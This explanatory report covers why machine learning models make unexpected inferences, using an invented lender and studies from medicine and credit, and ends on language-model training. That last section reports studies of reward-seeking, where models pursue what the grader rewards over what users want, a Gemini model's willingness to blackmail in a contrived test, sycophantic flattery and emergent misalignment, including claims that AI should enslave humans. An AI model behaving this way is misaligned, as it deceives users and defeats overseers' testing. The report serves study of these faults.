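# Unexpected inferences from machine learning models: their causes, how developers test for them, and what affected people may expect in law

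## What an unexpected inference is

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It takes in the details of a new case and returns an output, such as a credit score, a label for an X-ray or an answer to a typed question. The output is an inference if it states or predicts something that nobody supplied to the model directly. An unexpected inference is one that the model's designers did not anticipate, either in its content or in the way the model reached it.

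Wrong outputs often fall on people who never touch the system. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) recount how Michigan's MIDAS algorithm falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment-benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of those accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. The term "affected person" covers anyone about or against whom an output is used, whether or not they use the system.

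This report often refers to an invented lender and one of its applicants. The lender trains a model on 100,000 past loans, uses it on 50,000 applications a year, and refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default within 24 months exceeds 10%. It refuses the applicant because her predicted chance is 12%.

### How a model learns, and what its test score measures

The lender starts with a table in which each row is an old loan. The columns record what the lender knew when the borrower applied (income, existing debts, missed payments, length of credit history) and whether the borrower later defaulted within 24 months. The developer picks a type of model, which is in effect a formula with many adjustable numbers. A training program runs the formula on the old loans, compares each predicted chance of default with what the borrower did, and changes the numbers to reduce the errors. It repeats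 this until further changes stop helping. The resulting formula takes an application and gives the applicant's estimated chance of default as a percentage.

Nobody in this process writes a rule such as "add two points for the self-employed". The basic procedure adjusts the model only to match past outcomes more closely, and does not check whether a pattern makes sense or will last. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) explains that part of the power of machine learning is its capacity to pick up subtle relationships in data that people overlook or cannot recognise. That capacity is a good reason to use machine learning, but it also produces many of the surprises.

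A flexible enough formula can fit the old loans almost perfectly by memorising them, quirks included, so its score on those loans is worth little. Developers therefore set some examples aside before training begins, a step that Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the "one simple trick" on which the field turns. Suppose that the lender trains on 80,000 loans and keeps 20,000 back. Measuring the model on those 20,000 is a held-out test. The score is an average:

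$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the application behind loan $i$, $f(x_i)$ is the model's prediction, $y_i$ is what the borrower did, and $\ell$ is the penalty the developer has chosen for a mismatch between $f(x_i)$ and $y_i$.

According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), this average can estimate the model's average error over an endless supply of new cases from the same source. The estimate is sound if the test cases had no part in building the model, are independent draws from the same distribution, and are numerous enough. A careful lender with 20,000 spare loans can probably meet these conditions. The estimate applies only to the source of the test cases. If next year's applicants come from a different source, the score is still a fair estimate of the error on the old source, but the lender needs to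 know the error on the new one.

### Why a good score is weak evidence about unfamiliar cases

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a model's training data and the cases it is used on. Formally, the joint distribution $p(x, y)$ of inputs and outcomes differs between the two settings. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) distinguishes the ways this can happen. For the lender, the change might be in the mix of applicants, the overall share who default, or the chance of default among applicants with the same recorded details. In practice, these changes nearly always occur together, in unknown proportions.

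Unexpected inferences can arise in lending when the data change over time. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, list economic cycles, regulation, demographic change and the effects of the model's own decisions as causes of such change. Lenders tend to build a default model on loans from a fixed period and then use it for a long time with little change, according to *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026). All three models compared in that paper ranked borrowers somewhat less well on later loans than on held-out loans from the original period.

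The loss of accuracy can be much larger. In one task, Gardner and colleagues used data on home equity credit lines to predict whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within 24 months. They split the borrowers into two groups by an outside service's risk estimate, trained the model on one group and tested it on both. XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up many small decision trees, was 74.5% accurate on held-out borrowers from the training group and 43.1% accurate on the other group.

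Eight of the twelve methods on this task produced the same pair of numbers to the third decimal, and the drop is about the same size as the difference between the two groups in the share of borrowers who fell behind, roughly 31 points. One would see exactly this if the models gave nearly every borrower the same answer. If they did, the 74.5% did not reflect skill at telling borrowers apart, and nobody could have told this from the accuracy figure alone. The researchers also chose their tasks because a gap was present, so this one doesn't show how large the typical gap is.

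A more ordinary test is to apply a model to data from a later period. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained three types of model on 2013 loans from the platform LendingClub, of which 15.6% defaulted, and applied them to 2016 loans, of which 23.3% defaulted. The models ranked borrowers about equally well in both years, though not very well in either, but their predicted percentages for 2016 missed the observed default rates by seven to eight points on average. Shifting all the predictions by one constant removed most of that error, but no lender could have done this at the time because the constant depends on the 2016 outcomes. It is unclear why the default rate differed. The public data leave out loans that were still open, so the later loans may be a skewed selection.

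Such a result would be good enough for a lender that only needed a ranking, but the invented lender's rule depends on the percentage itself. Suppose its model learned from loans made in bad years, and everybody's odds of default have since fallen by a third. The applicant's 12% corresponds to odds of 12 to 88. Her odds are now 8 to 88, a chance of about 8.3%, so under the lender's rule she should have had the loan.

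Even where nothing has shifted, an average score can hide serious faults. A held-out test usually gives every case the same weight and treats every error as equally bad. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) warn in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that a system with 99% accuracy may have severe faults in the remaining 1%. For the lender, 1% of a year's applications is 500 people, and the score does not show whether those 500 are a random group or have something in common.

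### Unanticipated, unverifiable, non-intuitive

People call a model's output "unexpected" for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

People sometimes call an inference unexpected because nobody anticipated it, whether it is right or wrong. Whether an output is anticipated depends on the designers as much as on the model, since a team that has thought hard about unusual applicants will be surprised less often.

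An inference is unverifiable if nobody can check it against a known fact when it is used, because it is a prediction, an opinion or a statement about something unobserved. The the term comes from Wachter and Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), which raises concerns about important decisions based on predictive or opinion-based inferences and proposes a new legal right in response. An unverifiable inference need not be unexpected. A loan officer would also guess that a borrower with four recent defaults will default again, but nobody can check that forecast today. An unexpected inference can also be easy to verify. If a model labels a photograph of a husky "wolf", the output may astonish its designers, but anyone who knows dogs can check it by looking.

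The remaining case is a correct output reached by a route that nobody would guess. Selbst and Barocas distinguish inscrutable models from non-intuitive ones, a distinction that much of the debate about "black boxes" had blurred. A model is inscrutable when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". The test is whether a person can work through the model in their head and predict how a change in the input would change the output. Prediction is easiest when there are few inputs and the output moves steadily in one direction, without jumps. A model is non-intuitive when a person can understand a rule but cannot make sense of why it should hold. Selbst and Barocas avoid the word "counterintuitive" because it suggests the opposite of what one expected, whereas they mean relationships about which people have no intuition.

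Credit scoring has good examples of models that are non-intuitive without being inscrutable. *Credit Risk Estimation with Non-Financial Features* (2025) reviews earlier models that predicted default from the type of device a customer used, its operating system, the customer's email domain and the time of the purchase. These models predicted default as well as commercial credit bureau scores did. Some were logistic regressions, which add up one weighted term per input and can fit on a page. Anyone can see from such a model that the email domain counts, and by how much, but not why it should.

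Unexpected inferences can be welcome. In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, Björkegren and Grissen (2017) matched call records to repayment for customers of a South American telecom company that had extended them credit. Among customers with thin financial histories, models built on phone use predicted default better than models built on credit bureau data, including when tested on a different period. They worked about as well for people with no financial history, whom conventional credit scores cannot assess. The study covers only one company's customers, but the result from the second period makes a fluke less likely. Selbst and Barocas think machine learning is most valuable when it finds such "true patterns that exceed human imagination".

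It is hard to tell true unexpected inferences from false ones. Selbst and Barocas retell a case in which a model linked asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia. The link was real in the hospital's records, because asthma patients watched their breathing, came in sooner and got more intensive treatment. Anyone who knows the two diseases can see that asthma itself does not protect patients. If the model had relied on skin cancer instead, even a specialist could not have explained why the link should be believed or doubted. Selbst and Barocas discuss computer scientists who would in effect accept such a pattern unless an expert can see that it is wrong, and legal scholars who would reject it unless somebody can justify it. They object that both positions rely on intuition where it is least useful, since intuition can lead people to reject a sound model because it is unfamiliar and accept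 a false one because it makes a good story. They would rather examine how the developers built the model and what they wrote down in the process. The objection seems right, though a lender can also run a simpler check, as Björkegren and Grissen did, and test whether the pattern holds in another period. That check does not settle whether using the pattern is fair.

### The refused applicant

The invented applicant's 12% could come from any of these surprises. Suppose she is a nurse who came home last year after a decade abroad. Her salary is steady and she has no debts, but her credit file is only eleven months old. A loan officer would have guessed 3% or 4%. Perhaps 40 of the 100,000 past loans went to people with a similar history, so the held-out test includes about eight of them, far too few to affect the average much. With so few examples, the model may have scored her much as it scores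 other people with short files, most of whom are very young. Nobody at the lender anticipated this, and the good test score did not reveal it.

Even if everybody at the lender had expected 12%, they could not have verified it. The outcome lies up to 24 months ahead, and because the lender refused her, there will be no loan to watch. If she had received a loan and repaid it, that would have been as compatible with 2% as with 12%. The lender can only check the number across a group of borrowers. If the model's percentages are accurate, about 12 of every 100 borrowers at 12% will default and 88 will repay. The lender's rule turns away all 100 because of where the lender put the cut-off, and a perfect model would not change that.

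Or suppose that the 12% is accurate in this group sense, but that the formula would have given the nurse 9% if it had not counted the fact that she applied at three in the morning. If the model is a logistic regression, the developer can see the effect of the hour but still not understand it. Perhaps people apply at night because they are worried about money, but the nurse was on a night shift. If the model consists of 800 decision trees, it is also inscrutable, and the developer may never find out that the hour mattered.

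To reduce unexpected inferences, a developer has to find their cause, write down the expected outcome (what the model should do in a given case, stated before anyone runs it), test against that, decide how much testing is enough, and keep monitoring the model after release. This report covers those steps first, then the law. It explains what injured people, contract partners and people like the applicant can already demand, and how a standard based on expected outcomes might be drafted for them.

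## Finding the cause in models that classify and predict

The lender's developer wants to know why the model gave the nurse a 12% chance of default. Different faults could produce that number, and each may need a different repair. Collecting data on more loans can help if the old data contain too few people like her, but it won't help if the lender has been recording the wrong outcome. Much of the best evidence about these faults comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a model's output with a laboratory test or a patient's later illness.

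### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not reliably predict it elsewhere. If a stray mark appears on every training X-ray of a sick patient and on no others, a model can classify every training image correctly by detecting the mark, and nothing in training makes it use the lungs instead.

In 2020 several research groups reported models that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model from the same kind of data. They took 408 positive images from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 negative images from one American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections, such as the style of lettering, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly, and a model can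 score well just by recognising which collection an image came from. An article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the three worked, calls this "worst-case confounding".

DeGrave and colleagues tested their model on held-out images from the same collections and then on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. They also trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first set. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Whichever source they trained on, they report an AUC of about 0.99 on held-out images from that source. On images from the other source, the AUCs were 0.70 and 0.76, so the models lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing when the hospitals changed.

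A fall like that can have causes other than a shortcut. The model might have been too flexible, or the disease might have looked different in the two sets, since the images scientists choose to publish probably show more obvious signs of illness. DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler models, then counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. Neither change closed the gap.

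They also identified some of the shortcuts. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, often picked out the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. So the researchers swapped these letters between one positive and one negative image. The predicted chance of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to almost exactly 50%. The positive image's score fell, though its predicted chance stayed near 99%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score by as much, and only about four raised the negative image's score by as much. These figures come from a single pair of images, so they show that the letters can greatly affect a prediction, but not how often they do.

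Models trained on the Spanish data also did badly elsewhere, even though that set was meant to be cleaner, with positive and negative images from one region. A careless mixture of sources therefore cannot explain all of these failures. Some shortcuts also carry over between hospitals. The researchers found that models can detect a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back or from back to front, about as well in new hospitals as in the original ones. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a model that relies on sex will look accurate in both. So a developer who tests at a second hospital and sees no drop in accuracy cannot rule out a shortcut.

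DeGrave and colleagues recommended changing the task as well as the data, for instance by having models grade how much evidence of COVID-19 an image shows. *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with a similar task, predicting the severity of COVID-19 from chest X-rays.

A model may be relying on a shortcut if it scores worse on data from another source and its output changes when something irrelevant changes. In the nurse's case, the developer could change only the hour of her application. If her 12% changes, the model uses the hour. To find out whether the hour is a shortcut, the developer could check whether night-time applicants also default more often in other years and among customers who came to the lender by other routes.

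### Underspecification

Training the same type of model twice on the same loans often produces two different formulas, because training usually starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order. A number called the random seed determines those choices. When the resulting models score alike on held-out tests but behave differently in use, this is called underspecification. The developer then cannot use the held-out score to choose between them.

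The simplest example in D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, is an epidemic. In a standard model, the disease spreads at a rate $\beta$ and each infected person stays infectious for $D$ days on average. While nearly everybody is still susceptible, the number of infected people $I$ follows

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

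The early case counts therefore determine only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. If that difference is 0.2 per day, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ fits the counts as well as $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$, and the pair that the fitting program returns depends on its starting guess. About 30% of the population is infectious at the peak of the epidemic with the first pair of values, compared with under 5% with the second.

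D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same thing in full-sized models. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, changing only the seed. On held-out photographs the copies were 75.9% accurate on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so by the usual test they were interchangeable. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Distribution shift caused the fall in accuracy, which affected every copy, and underspecification caused the spread between copies. Held-out accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated images.

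The copies' accuracy varied most on pixelated photographs. When the researchers altered the brightness instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A larger model, trained beforehand on far more images, was more accurate on average and scored 55.5% on pixelated photographs. Its copies differed less than the ResNet-50 copies on pixelated photographs but more on low-contrast ones.

The medical example is more worrying because the differences are harder to notice. D'Amour and colleagues made ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting values for the last stage of training. For the four types of camera in the training data, two of the copies gave probabilities of disease that matched the observed rates about equally well. The same two copies gave clearly different results for a fifth type of camera, absent from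 the training data, and a clinic choosing between them could not have seen this difference in test results from the first four types.

Simple formulas can also have this problem. The same researchers built 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye from people's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so each model used a different set of variants, one from each cluster. All the models did about equally well on British people whose data had been held out for testing, but their scores on that test were only weakly related to their scores on people of other backgrounds (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order on both). A lender's logistic regression could have the same problem, because income, credit limit and the size of past loans carry much of the same information.

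Retraining a model several times on the same data helps to distinguish underspecification from a shortcut that any copy would learn from those data. If the letters on an X-ray improve the score as much as they did for COVID-19, every copy will probably use them. But if several ways of making the prediction score about equally well, copies can differ in the shortcuts they use. D'Amour and colleagues found that some copies of language models linked occupations to gender much more closely than others did, although their accuracy on the main task was similar.

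To check the nurse's score, developers can train ten copies of the model with different seeds and score her with each. If all ten give about 12%, the cause lies in the data or the type of model. If the scores range from 5% to 18%, the data did not determine her score, and her refusal depended partly on the seed. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the ten copies are only a few of the models that training could have produced.

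### Targets that stand in for something else

A model can predict its target well and still mislead people when the target is not what they wanted to know. Developers need an outcome that has been recorded in many cases, so they often settle for a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about.

The best-known case is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, which outsiders rarely get. The algorithm predicted what each patient's care would cost, and hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra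 appointments.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so the same score meant a sicker person if that person was Black. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The comparison behind these figures has a simple form. A score $R$ is free of this kind of bias if

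$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{White}]$$

which means that Black and White patients with the same score have the same average outcome $Y$. The verdict depends on the choice of $Y$. An algorithm can pass with cost as the outcome and fail with illness.

The hospital's averages help explain the gap. Black patients had 58% more active conditions than White patients but cost only 12% more. They made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference to unequal access to care, which means health systems spend less on a Black patient than on an equally sick White one. A model that forecasts spending accurately will reproduce that disparity. Testing its cost predictions on held-out data would not have exposed the fault, and neither would retraining the model any number of times.

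*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the findings concern one algorithm at one academic medical centre. However, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, which partly answers the worry about a single centre. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with the number of chronic conditions. The new target cut the bias by 86% on one measure, which strongly supports the diagnosis that the original target caused most of it. More recently, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, proposed a metric for finding such bias in the data before anyone adjusts a model. It uses a learning curve, which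 tracks how performance changes as the number of training examples grows.

To recognise a bad proxy, a developer has to compare groups of people with the same score on a more direct measure of what users take the score to mean. The lender should do this too. Its target is default within 24 months, but it wants to know whether a borrower will cost it money, and some borrowers fall behind and later pay everything with interest. Suppose people who have just moved between countries often miss early payments because bank transfers are slow, and the lender's records count them as defaulters. The nurse's 12% could then be an accurate forecast of recorded default, but not of whether the lender will lose money.

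### Extrapolation

A model extrapolates when it gives an output for a case outside the range of its training data. One way to make "outside" exact is the convex hull, the set of all points that one can reach by taking weighted averages of the training points:

$$\mathrm{conv}(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i x_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i = 1 \right\}$$

With two features, one can draw the hull on a graph. If income is on one axis, years of credit history are on the other, and each past borrower is a dot, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the dots.

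In a simple example with three past borrowers, one earned 20,000 a year and had no credit history, one earned 40,000 and had 20 years of history, and one earned 100,000 and also had 20 years. The hull is a triangle. An applicant with an income of 60,000 and one year of history is within the range of each feature but outside the triangle, where anyone with that income has at least ten years of history. A developer who checked only the minimum and maximum of each feature would not notice that she is outside the hull.

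Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *Should Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?*, counted how often this happens in real data. In a standard dataset on adult incomes, about half of the test cases lay outside the hull of the training cases. In more than a million patient records from the US Veterans Affairs health system, about 15% did. The test cases came from the same datasets as the training cases, so a model can extrapolate even if the population has not changed. One person outside the hull was a highly educated woman from Thailand with a managerial job and a low income, and nobody in the training data was close to her. Yousefzadeh and Cao give no error rates for cases inside and outside the hull, so their percentages measure how many cases were unfamiliar, not how much harm resulted.

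Yousefzadeh and Cao take a serious objection from work by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, which is that learning always amounts to extrapolation in datasets with more than 100 features. Features with yes-or-no answers show why. Coding each answer as 0 or 1 makes every combination of answers a corner of a cube, or of the equivalent shape in more dimensions. No corner is a weighted average of other corners, so a new applicant is inside the hull only if some past borrower gave exactly the same answers. With 17 such features there are 131,072 combinations, more than the lender has loans, and with 100 there are about $10^{30}$. If practically everyone is outside the hull, being outside cannot explain why a model fails for some people and works for others.

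Yousefzadeh and Cao reply that many applications use only 10 to 50 features, and that extrapolation can be frequent without being trivial. This is fair, but a lender with 30 columns may still have many that record categories, such as country of birth, and new combinations of categories can put ordinary people outside the hull. This might account for some of the cases in the income data. Yousefzadeh and Cao recommend reporting how far a case lies from the hull and along which features, which seems more useful than reporting only whether it lies outside.

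A person can also be inside the hull when the training data contain few or no similar people. If all past borrowers were under 25 or over 60, a 40-year-old could fall inside it although the lender had never lent to anyone of that age. The nurse may well be inside too, even though the data contain so few borrowers like her. A strange output therefore suggests extrapolation when the person has few close neighbours in the training data, whether or not they are inside the hull.

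### Correct inferences that nobody anticipated

Sometimes the developer finds no fault. Radiologists generally believed that nobody could tell a patient's race from a medical image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race, using three large collections of chest X-rays and several smaller sets of other images. When they tested each chest X-ray model on a collection it had not been trained on, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98. The AUC for mammograms was 0.81 on held-out images from the same source.

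They then tried to find out how the models did it, mainly by measuring how well each suspected clue predicts race without the image. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' disease labels gave 0.61 at best. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, the image models still scored between 0.91 and 0.95. Bone density did not seem to explain the result either, because the AUC stayed around 0.95 after the researchers removed the brightest parts of the images. Models trained on images from one hospital or one type of equipment could also still predict race, which counts against the sort of shortcut that DeGrave and colleagues found.

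The signal was present in more than one part of the image. In most cases, the models performed nearly as well with a ninth of the image as with all of it. They also still performed well when the researchers filtered out the broad shapes and left only fine texture, to the point that the radiologists on the team could not tell the image was an X-ray.

This rules out several simple explanations but does not identify the cause. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that a combination of features could be partly responsible, and that some bone may have remained in the images after they removed the brightest parts. One of their results also suggests that disease may play some part. When they trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC fell to 0.75. Balancing data often means discarding images, so a smaller training set may explain some of that drop.

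Other studies suggest that the answer varies with the kind of data. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes models trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were weaker and transferred poorly to other institutions. The experiments suggested that the models inferred race from traits already known to differ between racial groups, which would be an ordinary shortcut. However, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so the ability does not depend on images.

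A model that can detect race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. Gichoya and colleagues trained their models to predict race and did not establish any new disparity in diagnosis. They were concerned that diagnostic models also use race because earlier studies had found that such models perform unequally across racial groups. Those findings suggest that diagnostic models may use race, but they could have other explanations. For the lender, the study means that deleting the nationality column probably won't remove the information, because a model may be able to recover it from the other columns.

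### From symptom to cause

A case can have more than one cause. For example, the lender might have so few borrowers like the nurse that her score depends on the hour of her application in only some copies of the model. The table gives the first cause to suspect for each symptom and the check that would strengthen the suspicion.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The score drops on data from another source, and retrained copies fail in the same way | Shortcut | Change a feature that should not matter and see whether the output moves |
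| Retrained copies tie on the held-out test but disagree about altered or unusual cases | Underspecification | See whether the disagreement exceeds what chance would produce in a sample of that size |
| The model predicts the recorded outcome well, but people with equal scores have unequal needs | Proxy target | Compare groups at the same score on a more direct measure |
| Strange outputs cluster among people unlike the past cases | Extrapolation | Count close neighbours in the training data and measure the distance from the hull |
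| The prediction holds up on new sources, but nobody can explain it | A real pattern that nobody anticipated | Remove each suspected clue in turn and test again |

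## Finding the cause in language models

A language model is a program that continues text. It can have any of the faults described so far, and each of its several training stages can also add unintended behaviour. Suppose the lender uses a language model to answer applicants' questions and draft its letters. If the nurse's letter gives an invented reason for the refusal, the developer needs to know which stage to look at.

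In the first stage, the model learns to predict each word in a huge collection of text from the words before it. It gives a text of $n$ words the probability

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

and training changes the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters, to make the texts in the collection more probable. Next comes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Developers then often use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a task, a grader (usually another program) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is the reward signal.

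Fine-tuning and reward both apply to whole answers, without identifying which part the developer wanted. If a good answer happens to mention a goblin, training can make the model more likely to mention goblins, along with everything else in the answer.

### A reward that spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar after its launch in November 2025. The company checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to count those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the words were still not common enough to seem alarming.

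The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that goblin mentions were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose for the model. Nerdy's system prompt (instructions that the model receives before the user's first message) included a request for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

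A prompt that asks for whimsy might produce goblins even if training hadn't encouraged them, so this figure alone doesn't show that the reward was the cause. OpenAI therefore took answers the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers that mentioned these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. Those answers may also have been funnier in other ways, but training would still have strengthened the habit, because it makes the whole of a high-scoring answer more likely, including the creatures.

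A slight preference can have a large effect if training applies it many times. In an invented example, one answer in a thousand mentions a goblin, and each round of training multiplies the odds of such an answer by 1.05. After 50 rounds, only about 1.1% of answers mention one, so an early check would find almost none, but after 100 rounds about 12% do.

The reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI found that use of the words rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change made for one setting can affect the others. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had.

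Mentioning goblins is harmless, but rewards can also spread worse habits. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. Researchers have begun to study more generally which traits spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks.

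One such strategy is to work out what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for this strategy in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behaviour and that its users or developers preferred another. Later versions were more likely to choose the behaviour the grader would reward. A model that does this could do well in every graded test and behave differently once its users want something the grader did not reward. The result may not hold for all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a pseudonymous researcher, vigji (2026), tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on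 a single model family, so it does not show whether the difference comes from the models, their training or the details of the test.

### Habits that pass from one model to the next

Developers often fine-tune a new model on answers that an earlier one wrote. This can reinforce a rewarded habit in a loop, because the new model learns the habit from the old model's answers and then shows it more often. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become a habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

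OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of the creatures, and filtered training data that mentioned them. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins. This instruction doesn't remove the cause, so the mentions return if someone deletes it.

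A model can acquire a trait from training data that never mention it, so filtering out the words associated with the trait may not be a complete repair. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output not in a strict numerical format and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such change.

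The effect depended on teacher and student sharing the same base model, or a closely matched one. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain why. Suppose both models start with the same parameters. The teacher takes a small training step that changes its parameters by $\Delta\theta_T$, and the student then takes a small step $\Delta\theta_S$ towards imitating the teacher's outputs. Whatever inputs the student trains on,

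$$\Delta\theta_S \cdot \Delta\theta_T \ge 0$$

The student's change never points away from the teacher's, and outside a rare special case it points partly the same way. The student therefore picks up some of what the teacher learned, even from unrelated material. The proof covers only one small step, while real fine-tuning takes many, and in the experiments on open models preferences for some animals did not transfer at all. But successive versions of one company's model may well be similar enough for this to matter.

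*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), an informal update from a Google DeepMind team, gives some evidence from Gemini, a commercial model. Two unwanted traits that Gemini acquired in fine-tuning, confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a highly contrived test, came largely from the model that had written the fine-tuning answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the traits, but deleting the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda do not yet know which features of the data carry the traits. Developers have reason to record where their training examples came from, because reading the examples may not reveal the problem.

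### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Training a model on a few thousand examples of one task can change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance by recommending crimes or claiming that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of such questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned (roughly, harmful in ways its developers never intended), compared with none for the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

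Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, and they ran several comparisons to find its cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show it, so training on code was not enough to cause it. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did not show it either. The most informative comparison used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class. These models also did not become broadly misaligned. The cause seems to be the intent that the examples imply. Someone who hides a flaw in code written for a person who wanted help is probably malicious, and the model appears to learn to be malicious as well as to write insecure code.

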